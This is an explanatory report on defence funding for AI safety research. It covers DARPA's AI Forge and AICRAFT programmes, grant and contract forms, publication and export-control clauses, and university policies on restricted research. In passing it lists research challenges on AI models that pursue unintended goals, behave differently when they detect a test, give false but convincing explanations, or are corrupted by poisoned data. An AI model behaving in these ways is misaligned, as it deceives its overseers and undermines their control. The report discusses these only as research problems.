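# Military funding for AI safety research: the conditions attached and the risks to independence

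## What counts as a military funding offer, and what does independence mean for an AI safety body?

AI safety research aims to understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs, keep those systems under human control and make them hard to subvert. Philanthropists, AI companies and civilian governments fund it, and defence funders now do too. Defence funders include defence ministries, armed services, military research agencies and intelligence agencies. Some of their offers carry conditions, meaning anything the recipient must do, allow or refrain from in return for the money, whether written in the contract or just understood by both sides.

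Suppose a military research agency offers $3 million a year to a non-profit that tests AI models. In return, the agency wants to read findings before anyone else outside the team, have a say in hiring, and fill two seats on the steering committee, which selects projects and approves budgets. It doesn't ask the non-profit to change any results. The agency may have decent reasons for each request. For example, a few weeks' warning of a dangerous flaw matters if soldiers already use the model. It is harder to see what the non-profit would give up than what it would get, and the loss depends a good deal on what the non-profit produces.

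### Three kinds of AI safety body

An AI safety body is an organisation that studies, tests or reports on the risks of AI systems. It may be a state institute, a non-profit evaluator or a university group.

State institutes are part of a government, so they can't be fully independent of it. *The Alignment Project*, the web page of the UK AI Security Institute's research fund, says the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff and has priority access to top models. Its American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, voluntary agreements with developers, and joint work on evaluation with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.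 (The name fits a September 2026 executive order, covered by TechRadar in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The centre is also meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is closer to promotion than to testing. Outsiders can still reasonably ask whether a state institute's testers reach their conclusions without instruction from the departments that want to buy or promote the systems.

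Non-profit evaluators usually have several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all philanthropic, among FAR.AI's principal supporters. Epoch AI, which studies the trajectory of AI and builds benchmarks, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google and with a British government department, according to its *Support us* page. An organisation with contracts like these would already have had to manage money from funders with a stake in its work before it took a defence contract.

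A university group is part of a much larger institution with its own income and rules. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that 42% of research funding at Carnegie Mellon, a leading centre of AI research, comes from the US Department of Defense. A safety group there might turn down every defence grant and still work in a building that defence money helps to run.

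All of these bodies make judgements that other people act on but can't check. A minister or procurement officer who reads that a model resists misuse can't rerun the tests, and often couldn't get the same access to the model. Demand for such judgements is growing. In 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that include independent external audits, as TechRadar reported. A defence funder often wants to use the systems under test, so an unfavourable report can delay its programme. But its own personnel bear the consequences if a weak system goes into service, so it also has reason to want the truth. Both motives can be present in the same agency, sometimes in different offices.

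### Grants, contracts and "other transactions"

The legal form of the funding gives a first idea of how much control the funder will have. In the United States Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) sets out three forms. An agency must use a procurement contract when it is mainly buying property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. When it is mainly supporting a public purpose, it uses a grant if it expects no "substantial involvement" in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does.

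Under a contract, the funder is a customer that specifies what it wants and can complain if it doesn't get it. A grant usually leaves the recipient to run the project. Under a cooperative agreement, the funder is expected to be substantially involved in the work, though the chapter doesn't define "substantial". The hypothetical offer would probably be a cooperative agreement, because two seats on the committee that selects projects are hard to reconcile with an expectation of no substantial involvement. These criteria don't settle every case, however, because an agency may also use a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific instance.

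An outsider can infer much less about the terms of an "other transaction" agreement, because it falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for US government buying. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, the parties start from a "blank sheet of paper" and defence officials tailor the terms to the project. The result could be looser than a grant or tighter than a contract. A safety body with bargaining power could negotiate protections that no standard form contains, but GAO has also warned of reduced accountability and transparency.

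These agreements come in research, prototype and production versions. GAO counted more than $18 billion in defence spending through the prototype and production versions in fiscal year 2024, about ten times the $1.8 billion of eight years earlier. In 2025 the administration told officials to prefer these agreements, which made them the default for one of the Pentagon's main routes for acquiring software. The Pentagon may use a prototype agreement only if the project meets at least one of four conditions. The participation of a non-profit research institution can satisfy one of them, so a non-profit can be useful to the other parties apart from the research it does.

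Grants seem the gentlest of the four instruments, though that may be changing. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed to amend the rules for managing federal grants (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). All discretionary grants would allow "termination for convenience", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, so an agency could end a grant even if the recipient had followed its terms. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that political appointees would also review each discretionary award before it was issued, and that a recipient whose grant was terminated for convenience could no longer appeal within the agency and would have to go to court. Senate Democrats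 asked OMB in July to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the office's authority. If the rule takes effect in this form, grant recipients will still control their daily work but will have little assurance that the money will last.

### Basic, applied and advanced: what the budget labels cover

The Pentagon also sorts its research budget by type of work, using numbered categories. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) quotes the official definitions. Category 6.1, basic research, is study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Category 6.2, applied research, is study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need", short of developing a system. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers building components and subsystems into prototypes for field experiments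 or simulated tests, and is directly relevant to identified military needs.

In AI safety, a theory of how neural networks store information would fit 6.1. A study of whether a monitoring method catches errors in planning software in general would fit 6.2, and a trial of that method inside a prototype command system during an exercise would fit 6.3. Universities care most about the 6.1 money, because they received $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion basic research budget in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

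Widder and colleagues dispute the view, held by many academics, that the 6.1 label marks a moral boundary because basic research produces knowledge and only the army is responsible for how it later uses that knowledge. They collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023, used search and clustering tools to find relevant ones, and read a selection closely. A 2024 call for a faculty fellowship advertised "blue sky" research, but its aims included revolutionary new capabilities for the department and training students for the defence workforce. Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with the prospect of applied funding as a next step. The researchers conclude that applicants learn to frame their questions as the military would.

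The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Calls for proposals show what a funder hopes to get, but applicants know how to tailor their proposals to those hopes, and the paper doesn't track what the winners then did in the laboratory. The military purpose is also stated openly, since the official definition of 6.1 already requires a relation to "long-term national security needs". But the evidence does support the narrower point that a 6.1 label describes how far the work is from a product and doesn't show who chose the research question.

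### Five parts of independence

An AI safety body is independent when it can make five kinds of decisions for itself. It chooses what to study (agenda) and how to study it, including which models to test and what counts as a failure (methods). It decides who does the work and who can remove them (staff). It can publish its findings, including unwelcome ones, when it wants and in its own words (publication). It can also refuse a funder at the start or leave later (exit). These are worth separating because a single offer can heavily restrict some and leave others untouched.

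| Condition | Part it touches first | Where it can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Early sight of findings | Publication | Methods, if comments arrive while the analysis is still open |
| A say in hiring | Staff | Agenda, since researchers bring their questions with them |
| Seats on the steering committee | Agenda | Staff and exit, if the committee also approves budgets |
| Models, data or test sites that the funder supplies | Methods | Publication, if the funder limits what the team may disclose about them |
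| Short renewals, or termination at the funder's choice | Exit | All the others |

Exit has the widest reach because the other four freedoms are worth little to an organisation that depends too heavily on the funder to use them. Even if a contract guarantees the right to publish, a director may hesitate to use it if losing the funder would mean dismissing a third of the staff. Exit capacity, meaning how well a body could survive the loss of one funder, varies a lot with size. The agency's hypothetical $3 million would be a quarter of a $12 million total budget but only a tenth of a $30 million one, so the same clauses would put much more pressure on the smaller body. The question barely arises for a state institute, since it can't leave the government it belongs to.

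### Influence, the capacity for it and the look of it

Suppose the non-profit signs, and a year later reports that a planning model the agency wants to buy is safe enough to use. A critic who calls the report compromised could mean one of three things. The first is actual influence, which means that the agency's staff changed the report. To show this, the critic needs some evidence of what the report would otherwise have contained, such as earlier drafts, emails or a project that the committee dropped. The second is capacity, which means only that the agency could have changed the report. The contract and the accounts are enough to establish that. The third is appearance, which means that readers may suspect interference, rightly or not.

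People often confuse a funder's formal powers with its actual influence, but either can exist without the other. An agency might hold two committee seats for years without ever blocking a project. Researchers might also propose only what they expect a funder to like, even if it has no formal rights, and nothing in the contract would show this.

The appearance of independence probably matters more for an AI safety body than for most laboratories, whose experiments a rival can repeat. When a safety body has had privileged access to a model, often no one else can repeat its tests, so readers have to rely on what they know about who did the testing and who paid for it. A sound finding does little good if readers discount it. Still, if the appearance of influence were enough to disqualify funding, hardly any money in this field would be acceptable.

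### Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

Philanthropy is the easiest part to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Adding up all its rows gives roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These figures are rough because many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice when one fund passes it to another, and the totals cover training and policy work as well as research. They also include an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is hard to separate philanthropy from company money.

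OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the Alignment Project, the British institute's fund, and Amazon's share at the launch was up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. None of these totals include the companies' in-house spending on safety research.

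The same fund is fairly typical of civilian government money. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Its published list of backers includes British, Canadian and Australian public bodies but no defence ministry. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum analysis, government money overtook philanthropy as early as 2023. That is difficult to reconcile with the bulletin's figures for 2025 and 2026 unless the analysis counts something broader, such as the running costs of the national institutes.

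Defence funding is the hardest to total, but individual awards can be large. AI Forge is a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed with the civilian National Science Foundation. Its planned university projects would each receive $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Three million dollars is more than twice the Alignment Project's largest grant.

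A well-connected non-profit can probably afford to refuse a defence offer in 2026, because private giving is growing fast. University groups may find it harder. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy in the bulletin with the clearest academic focus, expects to give about $20 million this year. The UK AI Security Institute has closed applications to the Alignment Project and thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

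## What have defence agencies offered AI safety researchers so far?

DARPA made at least two offers to AI safety researchers in 2026. AI Forge pays universities to spend up to a year on a problem from a government list. The far smaller AICRAFT lent individual researchers a team of engineers for two weeks to test an idea of their own. The British and American government AI institutes also have defence ties, mostly because they are part of government.

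### How AI Forge got its research agenda

AI Forge originated in one sentence of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence called for DARPA to lead a programme in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the American state institute, CAISSI (then called CAISI). The programme was to cover AI interpretability (understanding why a system behaves as it does), AI control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system reliable under deliberate attack).

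According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants to the programme, eight frontier AI companies (developers of the most advanced models) met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies at a DARPA workshop in January 2026 and agreed on the problems that most needed work. DARPA mentions no university or non-profit evaluator among the participants. In June it published 15 challenges, five in each area, and promised to revise them every six months.

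This order makes some sense, because the agencies know where they want to use AI and the companies know their own models. Academics who designed such a programme without consulting either might waste a lot of money. But the people expected to do the research had no visible part in choosing the questions.

Civilian safety researchers would recognise most of the questions. Applicants can work on models that learn goals their makers didn't intend, on agents that behave differently when they detect a test, or on explanations that sound convincing but are false. The military purpose is clearer in the wording, since several challenges call for safeguards that won't degrade "mission effectiveness" or performance.

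One challenge goes further and settles in advance whether military systems should use continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after it enters service. A safety researcher might well question the practice, because an enemy could slowly corrupt the system by feeding it bad data. DARPA's position is that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and it wants applicants to make the practice secure. A team that suspects that the risks are greater would have trouble fitting its project into the programme. DARPA therefore influences the research agenda, the first of the five parts of independence, without any clause in a contract.

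DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they bring no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for some of them, such as stopping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, but less convincing for interpretability and control in general, which companies and philanthropies already fund. DARPA also hopes to "steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs, so it openly wants to influence more than the teams it funds.

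The list changed a good deal in its first revision. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the programme website run by the company GovSignals, sets out nine challenges for the second round. DARPA and its partners have added a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers the evidence for trusting a system in a particular mission. One of the nine challenges is control over AI systems that do research and development on their own, which also worries many people outside the military.

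### The money, and the companies' part in it

The first round of AI Forge projects had smaller budgets than DARPA had suggested in *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities on 1 June. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overhead, with cloud computing outside the main budget. That is large for one year of academic work, but half the $3 million that readers of the June document might have expected.

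The size of the whole programme is harder to work out. In a press release reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the defence department announces an agreement with NSF and lists AI Forge among their joint interests, with "$40 million" in brackets after the name. The release doesn't specify which agency would pay or over how many years. At the first-round cap, $40 million would cover about 26 projects. DARPA has mentioned only "several" awards a year, so the money may have to last for some time or pay for a lot besides the projects.

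DARPA promises university researchers frontier-scale computing and models, which few of them could afford. For many groups this access could matter as much as the money. DARPA tells the companies that the programme will expand their "national security credibility", let them help shape the tools for verifying AI systems, and put the country's best university talent to work on problems they share.

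The involvement of AI companies adds another party with a stake in the results. In the June request, DARPA warned universities that it would share their responses with outside reviewers, including representatives of AI companies once those companies joined. A company's staff could therefore read the research plans of a group that looks for weaknesses in its model and needs its goodwill for access. This conflict would exist even if the military had no interest in the outcome, and DARPA hasn't published rules for handling it.

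Other defence programmes pay for related research on different terms. In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning to make AI systems easier to verify, according to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026). *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports that the defence department also awarded $7.5 million over five years to researchers at five universities who want to make AI more reliable by similar means. That averages $300,000 per university per year, a fifth of what one AI Forge project could receive in its single year.

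The slower grant may still leave a group freer. Five years is long enough for a doctoral student to finish, and the professor knows from the start when the money will end. An AI Forge team that hires people with $1.5 million has to find new funding twelve months later. The team can submit a revised idea in a later round, but only if it matches that round's challenges, and the list of challenges may have changed twice by then.

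### Who chooses the projects

According to GovSignals, an AI Forge project goes through six stages:

1. A university joins the forum, the programme's membership body.
2. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme, sends members a call for proposals. Each university may submit one abstract on one challenge.
3. Riverside forwards the submissions to a Governing Council, which picks the teams that will go on to a "Pitch Day".
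4. The teams present their projects, and the Council picks the winners.
5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for twelve months and demonstrates its results to the Council.

Riverside handles the paperwork while the Council makes the choices, but neither DARPA nor GovSignals appears to have named the Council's members or explained how they were selected. The website lists 13 government sponsors. Eleven are defence or intelligence bodies, including the army, the navy, US Cyber Command and IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services. The other two are NSF and CAISSI.

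Sponsors needn't be Council members, however. NSF describes the forum as a body of "industry, university and government participants" that will identify, fund and manage the research, so companies and academics may have places on the Council too. The published description fits both a Council made up entirely of defence officials and one on which academics hold a third of the places. Each member's influence would also depend on the voting rules, which aren't public either.

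In AI Forge, the funders have set up their own committee, and universities bring proposals to it. In the hypothetical offer, by contrast, an agency wanted two seats on a non-profit's steering committee. The Council has complete control over which projects the programme funds, but it has no say in a university's other decisions. A laboratory whose proposal is rejected can still do the same work if it finds other funding.

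Universities have shown plenty of interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". That is generous, because a response was at most eight pages and committed the university to nothing. In August GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and West Point, but no active projects. The first round had closed by the end of that month, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. When the second round's challenges were posted in the autumn, with a timetable due on 23 October, the site still named no winners. So there are no AI Forge results to judge yet, and no team is publicly known to have had trouble with the terms.

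### What AI Forge asks of its researchers

The clearest conditions concern staffing. Each project has one principal investigator, who must spend at least 20% of their time on it, and any number of co-investigators. All investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. People on temporary work visas may take part, even as technical leads, but not as investigators.

Foreign participants, including permanent residents, also need approval before the pitch stage. Each one files a written justification and a government form with two identity documents. A professor with a green card is therefore eligible to lead a project but can't pitch it until the government has cleared them. After the award, changing the team or bringing in a consultant, an industry partner or another university requires further approval.

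These rules give the funder a real say over who works on the one project they cover, though the university can still employ whomever it likes. The official reason is presumably security, and defence funders have long used similar rules. Still, a group that expects to apply every six months would have a reason to recruit people who can get through the process, and that could affect who works there well beyond the project. There is no evidence yet on whether this happens.

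Under the rules, only US universities and military academies may lead a project, and national laboratories and other federal research centres can't take part at all. A non-profit AI safety evaluator could presumably join as a university's partner, with Riverside's approval, but it couldn't hold the award itself.

The ownership terms are more open than an outsider might expect from a military programme. GovSignals tells applicants to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify the work. It encourages Apache 2.0 but accepts equivalent licences with government approval. In June, DARPA had told universities that were unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. Critics of the military can also use and check any tools released on these terms.

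But an open licence only governs what other people can do with code after a team has released it. It doesn't settle whether or when the team may publish. A paper that explains how a deployed military system fails could raise objections even if nobody minds sharing the software behind it.

The best public evidence on whether teams can publish their results is the label "fundamental research", which in US rules means research whose results are ordinarily published and shared without restriction. DARPA used the term in its June request, and GovSignals requires all proposed work to qualify as fundamental research. This creates a strong presumption that teams can publish.

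Other parts of the June request leave room for doubt. DARPA asked each university whether it could support classified research and handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive government material that isn't secret. It also asked which government terms tend to prevent universities from signing a subcontract within 30 days, and gave publication restrictions as an example. DARPA may just have wanted to spot delays early, and the question doesn't show that AI Forge subcontracts contain such restrictions, but DARPA evidently knew that universities might object to them. GovSignals' published answers to applicants don't mention prepublication review, a funder's right to see results before release.

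### AICRAFT: two weeks of engineering

In March 2026 AE Studio, a technology company that also does research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), invited applications for a DARPA-funded trial called AICRAFT. The company reasoned that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while ordinary machine-learning engineers are much easier to find, so it offered to supply and manage the engineers.

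AE Studio planned to choose six researchers. Each would bring a hypothesis, spend about two hours a week with its engineers for two weeks, and receive a $1,000 stipend. The engineers would put in more than 60 hours of work, and the researcher would get a final report. The company would then recommend promising pilot projects to DARPA for a three-month extension. The application included a 500-word abstract and took less than ten minutes.

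The sums are too small to create much dependence. A researcher who falls out with AE Studio after a fortnight loses a report and perhaps the chance of an extension, but keeps their salary, which comes from elsewhere. But AE Studio described AICRAFT as the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, and argued that its success could lead to government investment on a scale that private philanthropy can't reach. A participant who believed this might want the pilot to succeed for reasons mostly unrelated to the stipend.

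Defenders of AICRAFT pointed out that its funding falls into category 6.1, basic research, and compared it to an NSF grant. The category doesn't show who chose the research question, but AE Studio set no limit on approach or scope and particularly wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested. Researchers had more freedom to choose their question in AICRAFT than in AI Forge, where every proposal must address an item on the official list.

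One prospective applicant asked who would evaluate the proposals and what those people believed about alignment, because a judge who wants slightly more reliable chatbots will favour different projects from one who worries about superhuman systems. AE Studio replied that it was evaluating the proposals itself, but hesitated to say exactly what it wanted. It also didn't say who would decide whether to expand the programme, though that was presumably up to DARPA.

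Others asked what would happen to data and code, since a two-week pilot might produce a useful algorithm as well as a report. They also asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the US government would own the results, and what a researcher would have to do before publishing them. AE Studio doesn't seem to have answered these questions in public. It had said that researchers with an employer would need to enter a subcontractor agreement, which would normally cover these points, but it didn't publish a copy.

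Applications closed on 27 March, and AE Studio expected to announce its decisions in April. It doesn't appear to have published the six researchers' names or any results since, so it is unclear whether the pilots worked or whether DARPA extended one. The lack of published information may mean little for such a small trial, but it leaves later applicants without an example to follow. People already disagreed about whether anyone should have applied at all.

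### The state institutes' ties to defence

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. Both are part of the government, and the announcement gave no details of money, staff or who would control the findings.

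A partnership like this could only give the institute access to specialists on weapons and military systems, whom it would need for some of its tests, or it could also give the laboratory a say in what the institute tests. The new name shows that the government wanted more emphasis on security, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

The American institute is more closely involved with defence research. CAISSI helped DARPA and NSF to shape the AI Forge challenges and is listed among the programme's sponsors. Its official tasks also include evaluation work with defence and intelligence agencies. An institute that tests models therefore also helps to decide what a largely military programme will study. There are good practical reasons to involve CAISSI's staff, who probably know more than most officials about where current testing falls short.

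In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, neither of whom works for the defence department. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, to which CAISSI belongs.

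In the same month, President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and keep America in the lead. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, the defence department's under secretary for research and engineering, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. If CAISSI found a serious fault in a model that the armed services wanted, defence and intelligence officials could now help decide how the government responds.

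None of this proves that anyone has changed an evaluation. But a minister or president can reorganise a state institute without offering it any money, so its contracts are a poor guide to its independence. That independence would need some other protection, such as a legal duty to publish results.

### Which conditions are on paper

The hypothetical agency wanted early access to findings, a say in hiring and seats on the committee. The two DARPA offers only partly match these requests.

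| Condition | AI Forge | AICRAFT | What the unpublished documents would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to findings | Teams demonstrate results to the Council after a year | AE Studio produces the report and recommends pilots to DARPA | Whether anyone may comment on, delay or block a publication |
| A say over staff | Nationality rules for leaders; approval of foreign participants and team changes | AE Studio picks the researchers and supplies the engineers | On what grounds the funder may reject or remove someone |
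| Seats | The Council selects every project | AE Studio selects the pilots | Who sits on the Council, and who decides on AICRAFT extensions |

The say over staff is the best documented of the three, at least for AI Forge. Access is the hardest to judge because almost any funder would normally expect a demonstration at the end of a project. What matters is whether the team can publish before the demonstration, or in spite of it. Neither offer's public terms include a seat for the funder on a recipient's own committee. Such requests may be rare, or funders may make them only in private negotiations with non-profits, which have less reason than a federal programme to publish their terms.

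DARPA's agreement with Riverside Research and the subcontract Riverside offers to the winning universities would answer most of the open questions about AI Forge. The agreement matters because a main contractor usually has to pass some of the government's terms on to its subcontractors. Each university will see the subcontract before it signs, and its lawyers can ask for changes. Until a university or the government publishes a copy, outsiders can't tell whether "fundamental research" comes with an unconditional right to publish or with exceptions.

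## How do conditions on access and publication work?

A military funding agreement may give the funder access to early results, raw data, newly discovered weaknesses in AI models, or models that a company has lent to the safety body. It may also give the safety body access to classified information, computing power or models that the safety body couldn't otherwise test. Either kind of access can limit what the safety body publishes, although the funder's access is easier to spot in a contract.

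### What the funder gets to see

A funder usually gets to see results early through prepublication review, which may let it only comment on a paper, or may also let it delay or block publication. In the hypothetical offer, a few weeks' notice would let the agency take a flawed model out of service before the flaw became public. The agency would need a right to refuse publication only if it wanted the option of keeping the flaw secret.

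A model's weaknesses are probably the most sensitive findings to share, because they can be used to repair the model or to attack it. An agency that runs the model will want the developer to fix them. But an intelligence agency that knows a rival government uses the same model may prefer that the developer never learn of them. The safety body may not know whether its funder wants a weakness fixed or kept secret, and the funder may not have decided.

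A company that lets a safety body test an unreleased model normally wants confidentiality, so the body may have promised to keep its test data private before a funder asks to see it. The funding contract can exclude such data from what the funder may see. The company might still hesitate to share a model with a body that reports to a military, especially if the company has customers abroad. There is little public evidence on how often this happens. Eight frontier companies joined DARPA's workshop for AI Forge, so American developers don't seem to object to military involvement as such. A European developer might feel differently about an evaluator that the Pentagon funds.

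### What the funder lets the safety body see

Classified information comes with the strictest duties. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Restricted Research* (1988), its policy on secret and proprietary work, the government controls where classified research happens and allows discussion only among people with clearance and a "need to know". It also limits publication of the results and access to the data needed to verify them. The limit on data access would hurt an AI safety body most, because readers already have to take many of its results on trust.

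Secrecy can also affect unclassified work. A researcher who has attended a classified briefing on how the military uses a model must keep the details out of every later paper, and can't always tell colleagues without clearance the reason for dropping a test. But a team that refuses all access to classified information may have to guess how the military uses the model, and could test it for the wrong things.

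Using a funder's computing power and models can make a team dependent on the funder, though it doesn't by itself require secrecy. The team may be unable to repeat or extend its experiments once access ends. If critics challenge an AI Forge paper two months after the project ends, for example, the team may no longer have the computing power or models it needs to respond.

### The promise in American policy

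The US government has had a general rule on publication since the Cold War. President Reagan issued it in 1985 as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials were worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology for military use, but a National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem.

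The directive covers fundamental research, whether basic or applied, but not proprietary research or industrial development, design and production. Its results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification, and before making the award it must consider whether to classify the work. In principle, then, an agency can make university research secret only through this formal procedure, and can't informally ask researchers to withhold unclassified results.

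However, the directive ends with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the then new directive, treated this phrase as a loophole. The exception matters for AI research because export controls rest on statutes, so the directive doesn't override them.

Defence officials have also needed reminders of the policy. In 2008 the Pentagon's head of acquisition told the armed services and defence agencies not to put security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. He was responding to concern about restrictions that had multiplied since the attacks of September 2001. Ashton Carter, a later under secretary, sent a nearly identical memo in 2010. The Federation couldn't tell what prompted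 the second memo, but one plausible reason is that some offices hadn't followed the first.

### The clause that requires permission

A defence contract can contain a clause with the opposite default. Its text is in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), and its number in the Pentagon's procurement rulebook, DFARS, is 252.204-7000. Under this clause, a contractor may not give anyone outside its organisation unclassified information about any part of the contract or any related programme. There are three exceptions:

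- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and the project involves no "covered defense information", a category of sensitive but unclassified material.

According to FindLaw's copy of the clause, the contractor must apply at least ten business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer and lists no grounds for refusing. The contractor must also include a similar requirement in every subcontract, and subcontractors must apply through the main contractor.

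If DARPA's agreement with Riverside Research for AI Forge contains the clause, each university would want a written determination for its own project, because the programme's general requirement that all work be fundamental research isn't the same as a contracting officer's signed decision. DARPA also asked universities about controlled unclassified information, which overlaps with the material that rules out the third exception, so a project that used it might lose its automatic right to publish.

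The clause belongs to the rules for procurement contracts, so it doesn't automatically apply to grants, and it applies to an "other transaction" only if the parties choose to include it. The Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to deal with fundamental research, 28 years after Reagan's directive. In February 2026 the Pentagon issued a "class deviation", a blanket departure from the standard text, for the part of the rulebook that deals with this clause (Department of Defense, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*). A safety body that receives an offer now would have to check the clause in its own contract, because the 2016 wording may be out of date.

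### How a publication clause can affect foreign staff

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even within a single laboratory. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) gives the example of teaching a foreign national how to design or develop a defence article.

Most university researchers rarely have to think about export controls, because the Commerce Department's regulations exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the regulations, explain that intending to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the research.

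A publication clause can remove this protection in four steps:

1. A safety group signs a defence contract that contains the approval clause, without a written determination that its project is fundamental research.
2. The group now needs an official's permission to publish, so it can no longer easily claim that it intends to publish its results freely.
3. The results may lose the exclusion. In a note to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explains that technology within the scope of the regulations becomes subject to them once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted.
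4. If the technology is controlled for a colleague's home country, the group needs a licence before it can share the work with that colleague.

A professor could therefore have to exclude a doctoral student from meetings even though nothing in the contract mentions nationality. (Other conditions, including some in AI Forge, mention it directly.)

The fourth step often won't apply. Technology that is subject to the regulations may still need no licence, depending on what it is and where it is going. A general method for detecting whether a chatbot hides its reasoning may not be on any control list. In that case the clause would limit what the group publishes, but the student could keep working. Software for a guided missile would come under a separate set of rules for defence articles. Berkeley Lab notes that almost all exports of defence articles need a licence, which the government generally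 refuses for countries under a US arms embargo. Most AI safety research is more like the chatbot example, but tests that involve weapons or military software could be more like the missile example.

The exclusion is also limited to what comes out of the research. Under another note to the same rule, controlled technology supplied for the project remains controlled. If a funder lends a university a restricted model, the export rules can apply to it even if the team is free to publish everything it learns.

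### Carnegie Mellon's rule and its exceptions

Universities can refuse approval clauses, and some have standing policies for this. Carnegie Mellon, which relies heavily on defence money, has had one since 1988 that covers all sponsors. It bars academic departments from "restricted research", which means any classified work and any other work that requires a publication delay of more than six months.

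Sponsors may still ask Carnegie Mellon University to delay publication for up to six months to secure intellectual property rights, or require 30 days to remove proprietary information that they supplied. Only the 30-day review is acceptable for work that a student needs for academic credit. In practice, the university tries to hold sponsors to less than the maximum. According to its *Publication Policy*, faculty normally won't agree to delay submitting a paper by more than 30 days.

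The main exception is for two "semi-autonomous" units outside the academic departments, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute, which may do restricted research. Professors can take part only as consultants or on formal leave from their departments. Restricted work doesn't count towards promotion until its authors can publish it, and students can't use it for credit. A university committee reviews all restricted projects each year and reports on them to faculty and students.

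The policy hasn't driven military money away, although some of that money presumably goes to the units that are exempt from it. The policy also gives professors and students a personal reason to avoid secret work. A small non-profit would find the policy harder to copy. It could adopt the time limits, but with twenty people sharing an office, it couldn't easily keep a secret unit separate.

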